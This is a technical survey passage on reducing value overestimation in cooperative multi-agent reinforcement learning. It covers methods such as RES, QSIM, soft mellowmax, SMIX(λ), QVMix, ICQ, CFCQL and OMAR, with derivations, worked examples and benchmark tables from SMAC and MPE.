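Double estimators and ensembles reduce the bias in targets by combining several networks. A learner with one network can instead average over several joint actions in the next state, or rely more on rewards the team has already received. RES (regularised softmax) does both. Pan and colleagues designed it after clipping and gradient penalties failed to stop QMIX's values from exploding in predator-prey.

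### A softmax over neighbouring joint actions

A softmax replaces the maximum with a weighted average in which higher values get more weight:

softmax = Σ_u w_u Q_tot(s′, u), with w_u proportional to exp(βQ_tot(s′, u))

At β = 0 this weighted average is the plain mean, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. Averaging over all Kⁿ joint actions would take too long, so RES averages only over the greedy joint action, which IGM gives, and every joint action in which exactly one agent departs from it. This set has n(K − 1) + 1 joint actions, so its size grows linearly with the number of agents. For five marines with 12 actions each, RES evaluates 56 joint actions instead of 248,832. The online network sets the weights and the target network supplies the values, as in Double DQN.

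Pan and colleagues bounded the difference between this softmax and the full one. Let m be the number of joint actions left out, Δ the gap between the best joint action and the best one left out, and R the largest reward in size. Then

difference ≤ 2R/(1 − γ) × m/(m + exp(βΔ))

The full softmax is a weighted average of a softmax over the neighbourhood and a softmax over everything else. The second part has a weight of at most m/(m + exp(βΔ)). The two parts differ by at most 2R/(1 − γ), provided that no estimate exceeds R/(1 − γ) in absolute value, a condition that exploding values violate.

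The bound shrinks exponentially as β grows, but it is nearly uninformative at the β of 0.05 that RES used with QMIX on MPE. Three predators with five actions each have 125 joint actions, of which 112 lie outside the neighbourhood, so the fraction is 0.985 even with a gap of 10. The neighbourhood softmax is therefore better understood as a separate operator than as a close approximation of the full softmax. In predator-prey, RES achieved higher returns with the neighbourhood than with all 125 joint actions or a random sample of the same size. Pan and colleagues attribute this to exploring agents mostly taking joint actions near the greedy one, which gives the network more data on those values. Training took 4.8 hours for QMIX, 5.2 hours for RES and 10.7 hours for the version with the full softmax.

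The neighbourhood leaves much of the noise in place, because every neighbour keeps the greedy actions of all agents but one. In VDN with five agents, ten tied actions each and uniform noise of up to ±b on the utilities, the maximum is 4.09b too high, and a plain average over the 46 joint actions in the neighbourhood is still 3.20b too high. Applying a softmax to each agent's utilities separately would remove more of the bias, but it would also mix every agent's inferior actions into the target at once. When Pan and colleagues tried this, the estimates were far too low and the returns were much worse.

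### Adding the observed return to the loss

The second part of RES is a penalty on the distance between Q_tot and the return R_t, the discounted sum of the rewards that followed step t in the stored episode. If y_s is the target with the softmax in it, the loss is

(y_s − Q_tot)² + λ(Q_tot − R_t)²

Half the derivative with respect to Q_tot is (1 + λ)Q_tot − y_s − λR_t, which is zero at

y = (r + γ softmax + λR_t)/(1 + λ)

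Training with the penalty is therefore the same as training towards y without the penalty, at a learning rate 1 + λ times as high. QMIX with only the higher learning rate still collapsed. Suppose r = 1, γ = 0.99, the maximum in the next state is 50, the softmax is 44, the observed return is 30 and λ = 0.5. The greedy target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, while RES uses (44.56 + 15)/1.5 = 39.7. The softmax alone would give a target of 44.6, and the penalty alone would give 43.7.

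The penalty also weakens the feedback, because it divides the learner's own estimate by 1 + λ. In the earlier one-parameter example, each refit multiplied the error by 1.188. With a correct return as the anchor, the factor becomes 1.188/(1 + λ), and the error shrinks once λ exceeds 0.188. If the maximum instead adds a constant c at every backup, the accumulated error falls from γc/(1 − γ) to

γc/(1 + λ − γ)

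At γ = 0.99, that is 99c without the penalty and 16.5c at λ = 0.05.

This penalty may have succeeded where the penalty on mixing gradients failed because it restrains Q_tot whichever part of the network drives the values up, and because it grows with the square of the error, like the rest of the loss.

The anchor must not include the learner's own estimates. Pan and colleagues first tried an N-step return, which adds N observed rewards to γᴺ times the estimated maximum N steps later. Even with the best N and λ, the values grew almost exactly as QMIX's did. The arithmetic is consistent with this. With γ = 0.99, N = 10 and λ = 0.5, the learner's estimates have a total weight of (0.99 + 0.5 × 0.904)/1.5 = 0.96 in the target. If every later value is 1.2 times as sensitive as the current one, the error grows by 15% per refit. With the full return and the same λ, the weight is 0.66 and the error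 shrinks by 21% per refit.

### Results on MPE and SMAC

Pan and colleagues tested RES on four MPE tasks with five seeds each. RES with QMIX beat VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, Weighted QMIX, QPLEX and MADDPG on three of them. On the fourth, covert communication, it matched VDN, QTRAN and QPLEX, while QMIX and Weighted QMIX oscillated. It also had the smallest bias in predator-prey. Adding RES to Weighted QMIX and QPLEX improved their returns and stability, and RES still outperformed QMIX by a wide margin when the predators sometimes repeated their previous action at random.

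In the ablation, the penalty alone kept the values bounded, though still too high. Adding the softmax removed most of the remaining bias and sped up learning. The softmax alone did not make learning stable, as expected if it leaves most of the feedback in place.

RES is sensitive to λ. When λ was too small, RES did not prevent the collapse, and when it was too large, learning slowed because the returns dominated the targets. The best λ in the grid was 0.01 for covert communication, 0.05 for predator-prey and the four-agent "world" task, and 0.5 for physical deception. Performance varied much less with β. However, β multiplies the values, so a useful setting depends on the scale of the rewards. Pan and colleagues used 5 on SMAC, a hundred times their MPE setting.

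On SMAC, RES had higher win rates than QMIX on every map tested, from 3m to the very hard MMM2, and lower value estimates. It also beat QMIX without the Double DQN rule. RES and QPLEX had similar win rates on 3m, at 98.4% and 97.1%.

### When a lower target is further from the truth

A third theorem shows that the bias of RES is at most that of the penalty alone, which is at most that of QMIX. The proof assumes that all joint actions in the next state are equally good, and that the errors in their estimated values sum to zero without all being zero. The first inequality needs neither assumption, because an average cannot exceed the maximum of the same values. The second inequality holds because an observed return is, on average, no higher than the optimal value, which under these assumptions is no higher than the estimated maximum.

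These inequalities compare signed numbers, so a bias of −20 satisfies them as well as a bias of 0. A negative bias could arise when joint actions differ in value, because the softmax then averages worse outcomes into the value of a team that could take the best joint action. The assumption of equal values excludes this case.

The softmax underestimates the maximum most in tasks that need tight coordination. In the 3×3 payoff matrix, (A, A) gives a reward of 8, while its four neighbours, in which only one agent chooses A, each give −12. If a next state had these five values and the network knew them exactly, the softmax over them would be 1.0 instead of the correct 8 at β = 0.1, the setting Pan and colleagues used for QPLEX on MPE. At β = 5, it would be almost exactly 8.

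Old returns pull in the same direction, because they usually understate what the current team could earn. Suppose R_t is D too low in every state, episodes are long, and the maximum itself is correct. The learned values then settle at

λD/(1 + λ − γ)

below the correct ones. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.05, this is 0.83D. The anchor makes up less than 5% of each target, but every later target contains it too, so most of the shortfall accumulates. Even λ = 0.01 passes on half of D. An equal shortfall everywhere would not change the ranking of actions, but real returns differ in how far they lag behind, and an action whose data are old can look worse than it is.

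Penalising Q_tot only when it exceeds the return does not avoid this. Pan and colleagues tried this and got nearly the same values, because the penalty was active 94.4% of the time on average. A smaller buffer would keep the returns more recent. They also suggested changing λ during training, which could weaken the anchor once the values are stable, although the feedback might then start again.

### Soft mellowmax

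Other smooth operators act on each agent's utilities before mixing. Mellowmax, for an agent with K actions, is

(1/ω) ln[(1/K) Σ_a exp(ωQ_i(a))]

Mellowmax moves from the mean towards the maximum as its parameter ω rises. Changing every utility by at most e changes the result by at most e, so for a single agent the update is a contraction with factor γ. The softmax lacks this guarantee, although *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports that using it in the targets of DQN and Double DQN improved their scores.

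Despite its guarantee, mellowmax can underestimate the maximum because it weights all actions equally inside the logarithm. With K actions, if one is clearly best, the result is (ln K)/ω too low. On the SMAC map 8m, each of the eight marines has 14 actions, so at ω = 5 each marine's value is 0.53 too low. With mixing gradients of 1, these errors add up, and the target is 4.2 too low at every backup.

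Soft mellowmax, which Gan and colleagues introduced, replaces the factor 1/K with softmax weights proportional to exp(αQ_i(a)). A clearly best action then takes nearly all the weight and loses almost nothing. Their results on six SMAC maps show the difference. These are average win rates in per cent:

| Map | QMIX | Mellowmax, ω = 5 | Mellowmax, ω = 200 | Soft mellowmax, α = 10, ω = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
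| 3m | 94.6 | 65.1 | 96.3 | 97.7 |
| 8m | 87.3 | 1.2 | 94.2 | 93.7 |
| 3s5z | 45.7 | 3.5 | 63.3 | 76.5 |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 19.8 | 97.9 | 50.2 | 83.7 |
| 3s6z | 16.1 | 3.8 | 32.2 | 49.9 |
| 1c3s5z | 60.2 | 8.1 | 61.8 | 66.8 |

No single ω suits mellowmax on every map, but one setting of soft mellowmax beats QMIX on all six. Unlike on the other maps, the heaviest smoothing did best on 2s_vs_1sc, which has only two agents and so accumulates less loss from smoothing.

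The convergence theory does not cover these settings. Gan and colleagues proved that soft mellowmax gives a contraction if α is at most ω/(exp(cω) − 1), where c = 2R/(1 − γ). For rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and ω = 5, cω is 1,000, so α has to be practically zero, which reduces soft mellowmax to ordinary mellowmax. They also gave a counterexample to contraction with α = ω = 1, in which the value sets (50, 1) and (5, 1) differ by at most 45 but their soft mellowmax values differ by 45.018.

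For a team, the mixing network can still amplify whatever error remains. Gan and colleagues' bounds assume limited mixing gradients, which QMIX did not have in predator-prey. Pan and colleagues ran soft mellowmax on their four MPE tasks with tuned settings, and it did not control the severe overestimation. (In DEMAR's tests, plain mellowmax coped with predator-prey but failed on two other MPE tasks.)

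### Weighting neighbours by similarity

QSIM, by Li and colleagues, uses the same neighbourhood as RES but weights the actions in it differently. The softmax in RES gives more weight to higher estimates, including those that are high by accident. QSIM instead gives more weight to actions whose effects resemble those of the greedy action.

To measure this, they train an additional network alongside the learner. An encoder turns an agent's observation, the state and one action into a short list of numbers. A second network takes these lists for the whole team and predicts everyone's next observation. Actions with similar effects should therefore get similar lists. In the next state, QSIM computes the cosine similarity S_ij between agent i's greedy action and each alternative j, discards negative ones, and sets the weights to

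w_ij = exp(κS_ij) / Σ_k exp(κS_ik), with κ = 3

The target is the weighted average of r + γQ_tot over the neighbourhood. As printed, the formula makes each agent's weights sum to 1, so the weights of n agents sum to n and the result must be divided by n. Without this division, five agents whose candidate targets were all 10 would get a target of 50. The accompanying theorem assumes a total weight of 1.

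That theorem, which states that QSIM's value never exceeds the greedy one, holds if the greedy value is the target network's own maximum. But QSIM, like Double DQN, selects the greedy joint action with the online network. Suppose the target network assigns that joint action a value of 4 and a neighbour a value of 6. With equal weights, QSIM's value is 5, while Double DQN's is 4. QSIM can therefore produce a higher target than Double DQN when the two networks have different greedy joint actions.

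Where QSIM does lower the target, the result is not necessarily more accurate. Li and colleagues tested the climbing game, which has these payoffs:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The best joint action is (C, A), worth 11, and each agent can reduce this to 0 or −30 by changing its own action. Suppose a learner expects to face this game at the next step and knows the payoffs exactly. QSIM values the next step at 8.6 if the alternatives have a similarity of 0 to the greedy actions, and at −6.3 if all actions seem identical. The greedy value of 11 is correct in both cases. QSIM assumes that actions with similar immediate effects have similar values, but a small difference in the next observation can matter a great deal later.

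On SMAC, Li and colleagues trained each method for one to five million steps with five seeds. The median win rates in per cent were:

| Map | QSIM with QMIX | QMIX | RES | VDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 99.4 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| 1c3s5z | 97.5 | 93.8 | 77.9 | 89.0 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 86.3 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 60.6 |
| 3s5z | 96.5 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 76.9 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 96.6 | 69.4 | 84.4 | 91.5 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 97.9 | 76.0 | 16.5 | 93.8 |
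| MMM2 | 75.6 | 38.3 | 72.4 | 3.1 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 57.1 | 15.0 | 0.4 | 23.1 |

QSIM beat QMIX on all eight maps, and its estimates were closer to the observed returns. RES was far less reliable here than in its developers' experiments. It nearly doubled QMIX's win rate on MMM2 but collapsed on 10m_vs_11m, and on five maps its standard deviation across seeds was at least 24 points. Its sensitivity to λ may partly explain this.

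Much of QSIM's gain probably comes from averaging over the neighbourhood, since a version with equal weights also beat QMIX. Similarity weights improved the results further. Keeping only the most similar actions made the results worse, as did hiding the state from the encoder. Setting κ to 3 worked best overall among fixed values between 0.5 and 8. The extra network adds little training time, with an average step of 232.0 milliseconds against 231.2 for QMIX.

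On SMACv2, QSIM still beat the baselines on terran_5_vs_5, terran_10_vs_10 and protoss_10_vs_10, but its margin over QMIX was smaller than on SMAC. Li and colleagues attribute this to the random unit types and positions, which change what an action does from one episode to the next and make the similarities less reliable. They also added QSIM to VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on two MPE tasks, simple_tag and simple_adversary, and on the climbing game, and each combination matched or beat the original method. The climbing result is hard to interpret as a correction of overestimation, because if the game lasts a single step, the target is the reward and QSIM cannot change it.

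### Longer returns

RES mixes the one-step target with the return from the whole episode. Multi-step targets are a gentler way to use more observed rewards. The λ-return averages the n-step returns for every n, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra step. (This λ is unrelated to RES's penalty coefficient.) It is easiest to compute backwards from the end of an episode:

G_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)V(s_(t+1)) + λG_(t+1)]

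The λ-return equals the one-step target at λ = 0 and the observed return at λ = 1. In Peng's Q(λ), the version common in QMIX implementations, the bootstrap value V is the maximum of Q_tot.

The learner's own estimates have a total weight of γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ) in this target. If the maximum adds a constant c to each estimate, the error accumulates to (1 − λ) times what it would be with one-step targets. The next table compares several targets at γ = 0.99. Its last column gives the response at which values start to run away, meaning how much later values rise for each unit rise in the current one:

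| Target | Weight of own estimates | Accumulated error | Runaway response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 0.990 | 99c | 1.01 |
| Four-step | 0.961 | 24c | 1.04 |
| λ-return, λ = 0.3 | 0.986 | 69c | 1.01 |
| λ-return, λ = 0.8 | 0.952 | 20c | 1.05 |
| RES penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.943 | 17c | 1.06 |
| RES penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.660 | 2c | 1.52 |

Longer returns therefore greatly reduce the effect of a constant bias but do little to reduce strong feedback. They also vary more from sample to sample because they contain more random rewards, and those rewards depend on the actions of older, exploring policies. With five agents, 12 actions each and ε = 0.05, at least one agent departs from its greedy action in 21% of steps. About half of all four-step returns then include such a departure after the first action, even if the data are fresh.

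Importance sampling is the standard correction. It multiplies each reward by the ratio of the recorded actions' probability under the current policy to their probability under the old one. For a team, these ratios vary enormously, and they become zero as soon as one agent takes an action that the current policy would never take. *SMIX(λ)* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) omits the correction. It trains QMIX's networks on λ-returns with λ = 0.8 and replaces the maximum with Q_tot for the joint action that the team took. Because the target contains no maximum, selecting overestimated actions adds no bias to it, but the learned values describe the policies that filled the replay buffer.

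To justify this, they bounded the difference between one SMIX(λ) update and one update of Q(λ), a method that does correct for old data. If M is the largest value in size and δ is the total difference between the two policies' action probabilities, the updates differ by at most

δγM/(1 − λγ)

For λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 4.8δM. In the five-agent example, the greedy policy and its exploring version already differ by δ = 0.42, so the bound is about twice the largest value and rules out very little. For the same λ and γ, the convergence theorem for Q(λ) requires δ below 0.013.

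The experiments are more persuasive. After a million steps, averaged over ten runs, SMIX(λ) won 61% of battles on 3s5z against 16% for QMIX, 84% against 15% on 3s_vs_3z, and 75% against 30% on 25m, which has 25 agents. The two were level on 8m. Part of the gap is due to QMIX learning more slowly, since it eventually won every battle on 3s_vs_3z after about twice as many steps. The same change raised VDN's win rate on MMM from 72% to 91%, so the benefit does not depend on the mixing network.

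The best return length varied by map. On 3s5z the full return was worst and four steps were best, while on 2s_vs_1sc the one-step target was worst and 16 steps were best. λ = 0.8 did well on both. Yao and colleagues also found that a buffer of 1,500 episodes worked better than one of 5,000 or one that held only the latest four. A small buffer limits how far the old policies can differ from the current one, but one that is too small wastes data.

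Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested Peng's Q(λ) in a carefully tuned QMIX. It sped up learning, but λ = 0.9 hurt performance. They recommend small values and used 0.3 for their best result on 6h_vs_8z. They also found that a replay buffer of 5,000 episodes was more stable than one of 20,000. Their tuned QMIX won 100% of games on corridor and 93% on both 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, while their untuned version won at most 3% on these maps. They also changed the optimiser, the network size and the exploration schedule, so the longer returns explain only part of the improvement. *Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Non-signalized Intersections* (2022) uses a similar set of changes, plus reward clipping, and reports that they improved QMIX at steering vehicles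 through junctions without traffic lights.

These results affect how to judge any remedy that uses QMIX as its baseline. Hu and colleagues report 98% on MMM2 for QMIX even before tuning, whereas Li and colleagues' QMIX reached 38.3% after two million steps. A method that beats a briefly trained QMIX with default settings may only be learning faster, and it might lose some of its advantage against a tuned baseline.

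### A separate network for state values

QVMix, the method of Leroy and colleagues, keeps one-step targets but replaces the maximum with V, its separate estimate of the next state's value. Q_tot and V learn from the same target:

y = r + γV(s′; φ⁻)

where φ⁻ are the parameters of V's target network. Q_tot moves towards y for the stored joint action, and V moves towards y for the state. The agents still choose actions by maximizing their utilities.

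Suppose the next state has one joint action worth 10 and another worth 0, and the team took the better one in 70% of the stored episodes. V settles at 7, so the target is about 3 too low. As the team improves and new episodes replace the old ones, V rises towards 10. Q_tot estimates the return from taking one joint action and then following the policies that filled the buffer, and by acting greedily on Q_tot the team improves on those policies one step at a time. Noise in the values of individual joint actions cannot inflate V, but V lags behind the value of the current policy.

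This design should also weaken runaway feedback, because V's targets use the value of the state that came next in the episode. That state is also a training example, unlike many of the greedy joint actions in QMIX's targets.

QVMix-Max instead trains V on r + γ max Q_tot(s′, u′), so an overestimated joint action raises V for the preceding state. Because V averages over all the stored transitions from a state, a chance overestimate following one of them affects V less than it would affect QMIX's target.

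Leroy and colleagues compared the methods on eight SMAC maps. QVMix had a large lead on 3s5z, but the differences on the other seven maps were small. QMIX, QVMix and QVMix-Max all had win rates above 93% on those seven, and QMIX led on MMM with 100% against 93.3% for QVMix.

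## Keeping targets conservative when data are fixed

In offline learning, the team trains on a fixed set of recorded episodes and never acts in the environment. This suits tasks in which experiments are dangerous or expensive. An online team that overestimates a joint action will probably try it and find out what it is worth, but with fixed data, the maximum can keep selecting the same overestimated joint action, with no new experience to correct the estimate.

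### Joint actions missing from the data

A learner can fit its data perfectly and still have a badly wrong maximum. Suppose the data from the repair game include the payoffs for neither agent repairing (−20), only agent 1 repairing (−1) and only agent 2 repairing (−2), but not for both repairing. VDN can fit these three payoffs exactly, but its value for both repairing is then −1 − 2 + 20 = 17, while the true payoff is −3. The maximum selects this joint action, and more training on the same data doesn't correct its value because the loss is already zero. This kind of mistake is called extrapolation error.

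Such gaps become more common as teams grow. Suppose each agent's greedy action in the next state matches its recorded action with probability 0.8, independently of the others. All n match with probability 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.33 for five agents and 0.11 for ten. Unless another episode contains the greedy joint action, the ten-agent learner bootstraps from an unrecorded one in about nine targets out of ten. Coverage falls more slowly if the recorded agents coordinated their actions.

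Yang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Believe What You See*, bounded how far this error spreads in a deterministic task. Let p be the largest probability that a recorded step leads to an unrecorded joint action, q the largest probability that it leads to a recorded one, and e the largest error that an unrecorded joint action adds in one step. The error in the recorded values is then at most

γpe / [(1 − γ)(1 − γq)]

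They conclude that the error is proportional to p. However, if coverage is the same everywhere, q equals 1 − p and the bound levels off quickly as p increases. At γ = 0.99, it is 50e for p = 0.01, 95e for p = 0.2 and 99e for p = 0.89. A small gap in coverage can therefore cause much of the largest error the bound allows. The bound also treats e as fixed, but in a neural network e can grow with the values.

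Two small experiments produced such growth. Yang, Ma and colleagues used BCQ to train teams on 32 episodes from a two-state task. BCQ uses a generative model to limit the maximum to actions similar to those in the data, but its values still diverged with four agents. In *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Shao, Qu and colleagues trained QMIX on 1,000 samples from a three-state task with five agents. Every sample's reward exceeded 80% of the maximum, but QMIX's values grew exponentially and its policy was poor. Good data alone did not prevent this, perhaps because they contained no bad outcomes to hold down the values of bad actions.

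### Bootstrapping only from recorded actions

Implicit constraint Q-learning (ICQ), the method of Yang, Ma and colleagues, never evaluates an unrecorded joint action in a target. Its derivation starts from the policy π that earns the most under the current values while staying within a set distance of μ, the policy that produced the data. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the solution is

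π(u | s) = μ(u | s) exp(Q_tot(s, u)/α) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the average of exp(Q_tot/α) over the actions μ takes in s. The learner can therefore estimate the value of π by reweighting recorded actions, without knowing μ's probabilities:

y = r + γ [exp(Q_tot(s′, u′)/α) / Z(s′)] Q_tot(s′, u′)

Here u′ is the joint action the team actually took next. Suppose 70% of the records from s′ contain a joint action worth 10 and the rest contain one worth 0. At α = 5, their weights are 1.35 and 0.18, so the weighted average for the next state's value is 9.5. QVMix, which averages without weights, would give 7. An unrecorded joint action with an estimate of 50 has no effect. The result approaches the best recorded value as α shrinks and the plain average as α grows.

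For teams, ICQ makes Q_tot a weighted sum of utilities plus a bias, with weights w_i that depend on the histories. The exponential of this sum is a product, so each agent can learn its policy separately by imitating its own recorded actions, with more weight on those with a high exp(w_i Q_i/α). *Offline Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the data must record all the agents' actions together. ICQ also has the projection error of an additive function, so with a small α its values could still diverge on uniform data that contain every joint action.

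Yang, Ma and colleagues tested ICQ on StarCraft II with 3,000 episodes per map, drawn evenly from policies of three quality levels. Over five runs, ICQ earned the highest returns on maps with three, five and ten agents. QMIX and team versions of BCQ and conservative Q-learning did poorly, while behaviour cloning, which simply imitates the data, did fairly well. On the MMM map, replacing ICQ's target with other multi-step targets gave wrong value estimates and poor returns. Removing the separate policy weights also hurt performance, even though the estimated values were then below the true ones, so avoiding overestimation was not enough for good play.

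### Why a penalty on joint actions grows so fast

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps the usual target and adds a penalty to the loss. Shao and colleagues write its direct extension to teams as

α[E_(v∼π) Q_tot(s, v) − Q_tot(s, u)] + ½(y − Q_tot(s, u))²

The bracket lowers the values of the joint actions v that the current policy π would choose and raises the value of the recorded one, u. To find the size of the effect, suppose the learner stores a separate value for every joint action, and let β(u) be the share of records in that state that contain u. Setting the derivative for u to zero gives

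α[π(u) − β(u)] + β(u)[Q_tot(s, u) − y] = 0

Q_tot(s, u) = y − α[π(u)/β(u) − 1]

A greedy policy has π(u) = 1 at its chosen joint action, whose value therefore falls by α(1/β(u) − 1). If the agents acted independently in the data, β(u) is the product of their individual shares, so its inverse grows exponentially with team size. The table gives the resulting penalty when each agent's greedy action makes up 80% or 50% of its records:

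| Agents | Penalty at 80% | Penalty at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25α | 1α |
| 3 | 0.95α | 7α |
| 5 | 2.05α | 31α |
| 10 | 8.31α | 1,023α |

This is the penalty for one backup, and at γ = 0.99 it can accumulate to 100 times that amount. Reducing α for larger teams lowers every entry but leaves the penalty very uneven between states. For ten agents, the penalty is about 1,500 times larger at a share of 50% than at 95%, compared with 19 times for a single agent. A smaller α that suits well-covered states could still make values far too low in other states.

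The exponential growth depends on the agents acting independently. If all ten agents took their greedy actions together in 80% of the records, the penalty would be 0.25α, the same as for one agent.

### Penalising one agent's deviation at a time

Counterfactual conservative Q-learning (CFCQL), the method of Shao and colleagues, changes one agent's action while keeping its teammates' recorded actions. Its penalty is

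α[Σ_i λ_i E_(a∼π_i) Q_tot(s, a, u_−i) − Q_tot(s, u)]

where u_−i contains the recorded actions of everyone except agent i, and the weights λ_i add up to 1. The same derivation now lowers the greedy joint action by α(Σ_i λ_i/β_i − 1), where β_i is the share of agent i's greedy action. With equal shares, the penalty stays in the first row of the table however large the team is. In practice, CFCQL replaces the expectation with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over agent i's actions, and gives more weight to agents that depart further from the data.

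Shao and colleagues also bounded the loss of return due to the penalty. If every agent takes each of its actions with probability at least ε in the data, the loss is at most α(1/ε − 1)/(1 − γ) for CFCQL. For the joint penalty with n agents, 1/εⁿ replaces 1/ε. With five agents and ε = 0.1, the factor in brackets is 9 for CFCQL and 99,999 for the joint penalty. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the joint penalty always does worse.

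CFCQL never directly penalises a joint action in which two agents deviate from the dataset. With QMIX, the penalty can still lower that joint action's value indirectly, because lowering an agent's utility for an action cannot raise the value of any joint action that contains it. An unrestricted critic doesn't guarantee this, so for continuous actions Shao and colleagues also train each agent's policy with its teammates' actions taken from the dataset. They found this step critical on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose joints are divided among agents.

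"Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning" (CFCQL) tested the effect of team size on Equal Line, a task in which agents must space themselves evenly along a line. The data were 1,000 episodes from a fully trained QMIX team. As the number of agents grew, performance relative to that team dropped sharply with the joint penalty but stayed roughly constant with CFCQL.

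On StarCraft II, they used four maps with three to six agents, four datasets per map and five runs per method. The table averages the reported win rates over the maps, in per cent. Medium data come from a partly trained team, and medium-replay data from its replay buffer:

| Data | Joint CQL | ICQ | OMAR | Behaviour cloning | CFCQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 7.0 | 16.5 | 9.5 | 23.0 | 34.5 |
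| Medium-replay | 9.3 | 16.8 | 6.8 | 15.8 | 27.5 |
| Mixed | 21.5 | 41.8 | 17.5 | 28.3 | 67.3 |
| Expert | 37.8 | 70.0 | 48.3 | 84.3 | 88.0 |

CFCQL's advantage is smallest on expert data, where simple imitation is nearly as good. With those data, joint CQL won 92% of battles with three agents and none with six. But it won 58% on one map with five agents and 1% on another, so team size only partly explains the differences in its win rate.

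### Searching under a conservative critic

Pan, Huang and colleagues (2021) introduced OMAR in *Plan Better Amid Conservatism* to address a different failure. In the basic version, each agent has its own CQL critic, so no penalty on joint actions can explode. Yet on Spread, where agents must cover separate landmarks, CQL's improvement over the recorded policy shrank as the team grew from one agent to five. It did not shrink when each agent had its own fixed landmark and no need to coordinate. Pan and colleagues traced the problem to policies that followed the critic's gradient and stopped at a local maximum.

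OMAR adds a sampled search like COMIX's, except that every candidate action helps to set the mean of the next round's normal distribution, with more weight on those that the critic scores highly. (The printed formula for the new standard deviation omits the division by the number of samples, so used literally it would widen the search.) If â_i is the best action found, agent i's policy maximises

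(1 − τ) Q_i(o_i, π_i(o_i)) − τ(π_i(o_i) − â_i)²

Suppose the critic has a peak of 5 at action 0.2 and a peak of 9 at 0.8. The critic's gradient is zero for a policy at 0.2, but the second term pulls the policy towards 0.8. This pull must overcome the downhill slope between the peaks. At τ = 0.5 and action 0.3, a slope steeper than −1 outweighs it. The best τ therefore depends on the scale of the values, which may be one reason OMAR was sensitive to τ.

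The search needs a conservative critic. It adds little to a QMIX learner with few actions, because each agent can already compare all of its actions.

Pan, Huang and colleagues built four types of data for three MPE tasks, with a million steps in most datasets. Shao and colleagues later reused these data, which allows a comparison across both papers. The scores below average the three tasks, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert, and each method had five runs per dataset:

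| Data | ICQ | CQL per agent | Joint CQL | OMAR | CFCQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.2 | 9.9 | 27.5 | 17.1 | 69.6 |
| Medium-replay | 20.0 | 24.8 | 16.9 | 42.6 | 65.6 |
| Medium | 54.8 | 51.5 | 45.6 | 63.1 | 75.8 |
| Expert | 108.8 | 88.0 | 73.4 | 113.8 | 116.6 |

OMAR scored higher than per-agent CQL in every reported comparison. On four StarCraft maps with two to nine agents, its average gain was 76.7%. On HalfCheetah with medium data, OMAR scored 80.4, compared with 50.4 for CQL and 73.6 for ICQ. CFCQL later scored 80.5 on the same task and data. With random data, CFCQL scored 39.7 and OMAR scored 13.5.

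### What later work kept and replaced

OMAR's results have not held up well when others have tested it. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Global-to-Local Value Regularization* (2023) introduced OMIGA, a method that also avoids unrecorded actions when it learns values. On HalfCheetah with medium data, OMIGA earned a return of 3,608, ICQ 2,549 and OMAR −266. These are raw returns on different data, so they are not comparable with the earlier scores. But OMAR ranked above ICQ in those scores, and the reversal is so large that implementation or data must matter a great deal.

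*Oryx* (2025) still uses ICQ's target, in a sequence model built for many agents. Per-agent CQL is also still used in applications, such as dividing a communication network's capacity in *XAI-Guided Conservative Decentralized Execution for Offline Multi-Agent Network Slicing* (2026). Imitation penalties are a simpler alternative, but Kim and Sycara (2025) report in *B3C* that, in teams, these penalties easily become too strict or let the critic diverge.

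Later work applies the idea behind CFCQL to the target instead of the penalty. *Partial Action Replacement* (2025) presents SPaCQL, which taksome agents' next actions from the current policy and keeps the recorded actions for the rest. In the example with 80% coverage, the resulting joint action has an 80% chance of matching the record if one of the ten agents' actions is replaced, but an 11% chance if all ten are. SPaCQL uses uncertainty estimates to weigh the different replacement choices. Its error bound grows in proportion to the number of agents whose actions it replaces, provided the agents acted independently in the data. PLCQL, from *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL* (2026), learns which agents to replace in each state, because uncertainty alone does not favour the groups that coordinate best.

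The broadest recent comparison suggests that the target may not be the main problem. Lee and colleagues carried out 16,384 training runs on four continuous tasks, combining four value structures, three targets and two ways of training policies. A QMIX-style mixing network came first or second in 17 of 24 settings. Changing the target mattered much less, although the two targets that avoid the current policy's actions did slightly better than the ordinary one. Policies trained by weighted imitation, much as in ICQ, were more reliable than those that maximised the critic with an imitation penalty.

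The mixing network's values had exploded on expert data, so Lee and colleagues first divided the critic's squared error by the square of the values' average deviation within the batch. In plain gradient descent, this lowers the learning rate as the values spread out. The change kept the values stable in the two-agent ant task, but it does not alter which values fit the targets best, so it cannot remove a feedback loop that would persist even if the critic fit its targets exactly.

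The comparison left out explicit penalties such as CFCQL's because they do not extend naturally to online learning, so it does not show that such penalties are useless. It also used tasks with dense rewards and fairly weak interaction between agents, where failing to coordinate may do less harm.

### The price of caution

Whether a learner should assign a conservative value to an unrecorded joint action depends on how the agents' contributions combine. In the repair game, a conservative value prevents a mistake because the second repair is redundant. If each repair had prevented a separate loss, the additive prediction of 17 would have been right, and a learner that considered only recorded values would have received −1, which is 18 less. The three records are identical in both cases, so no offline method can distinguish them without further assumptions.

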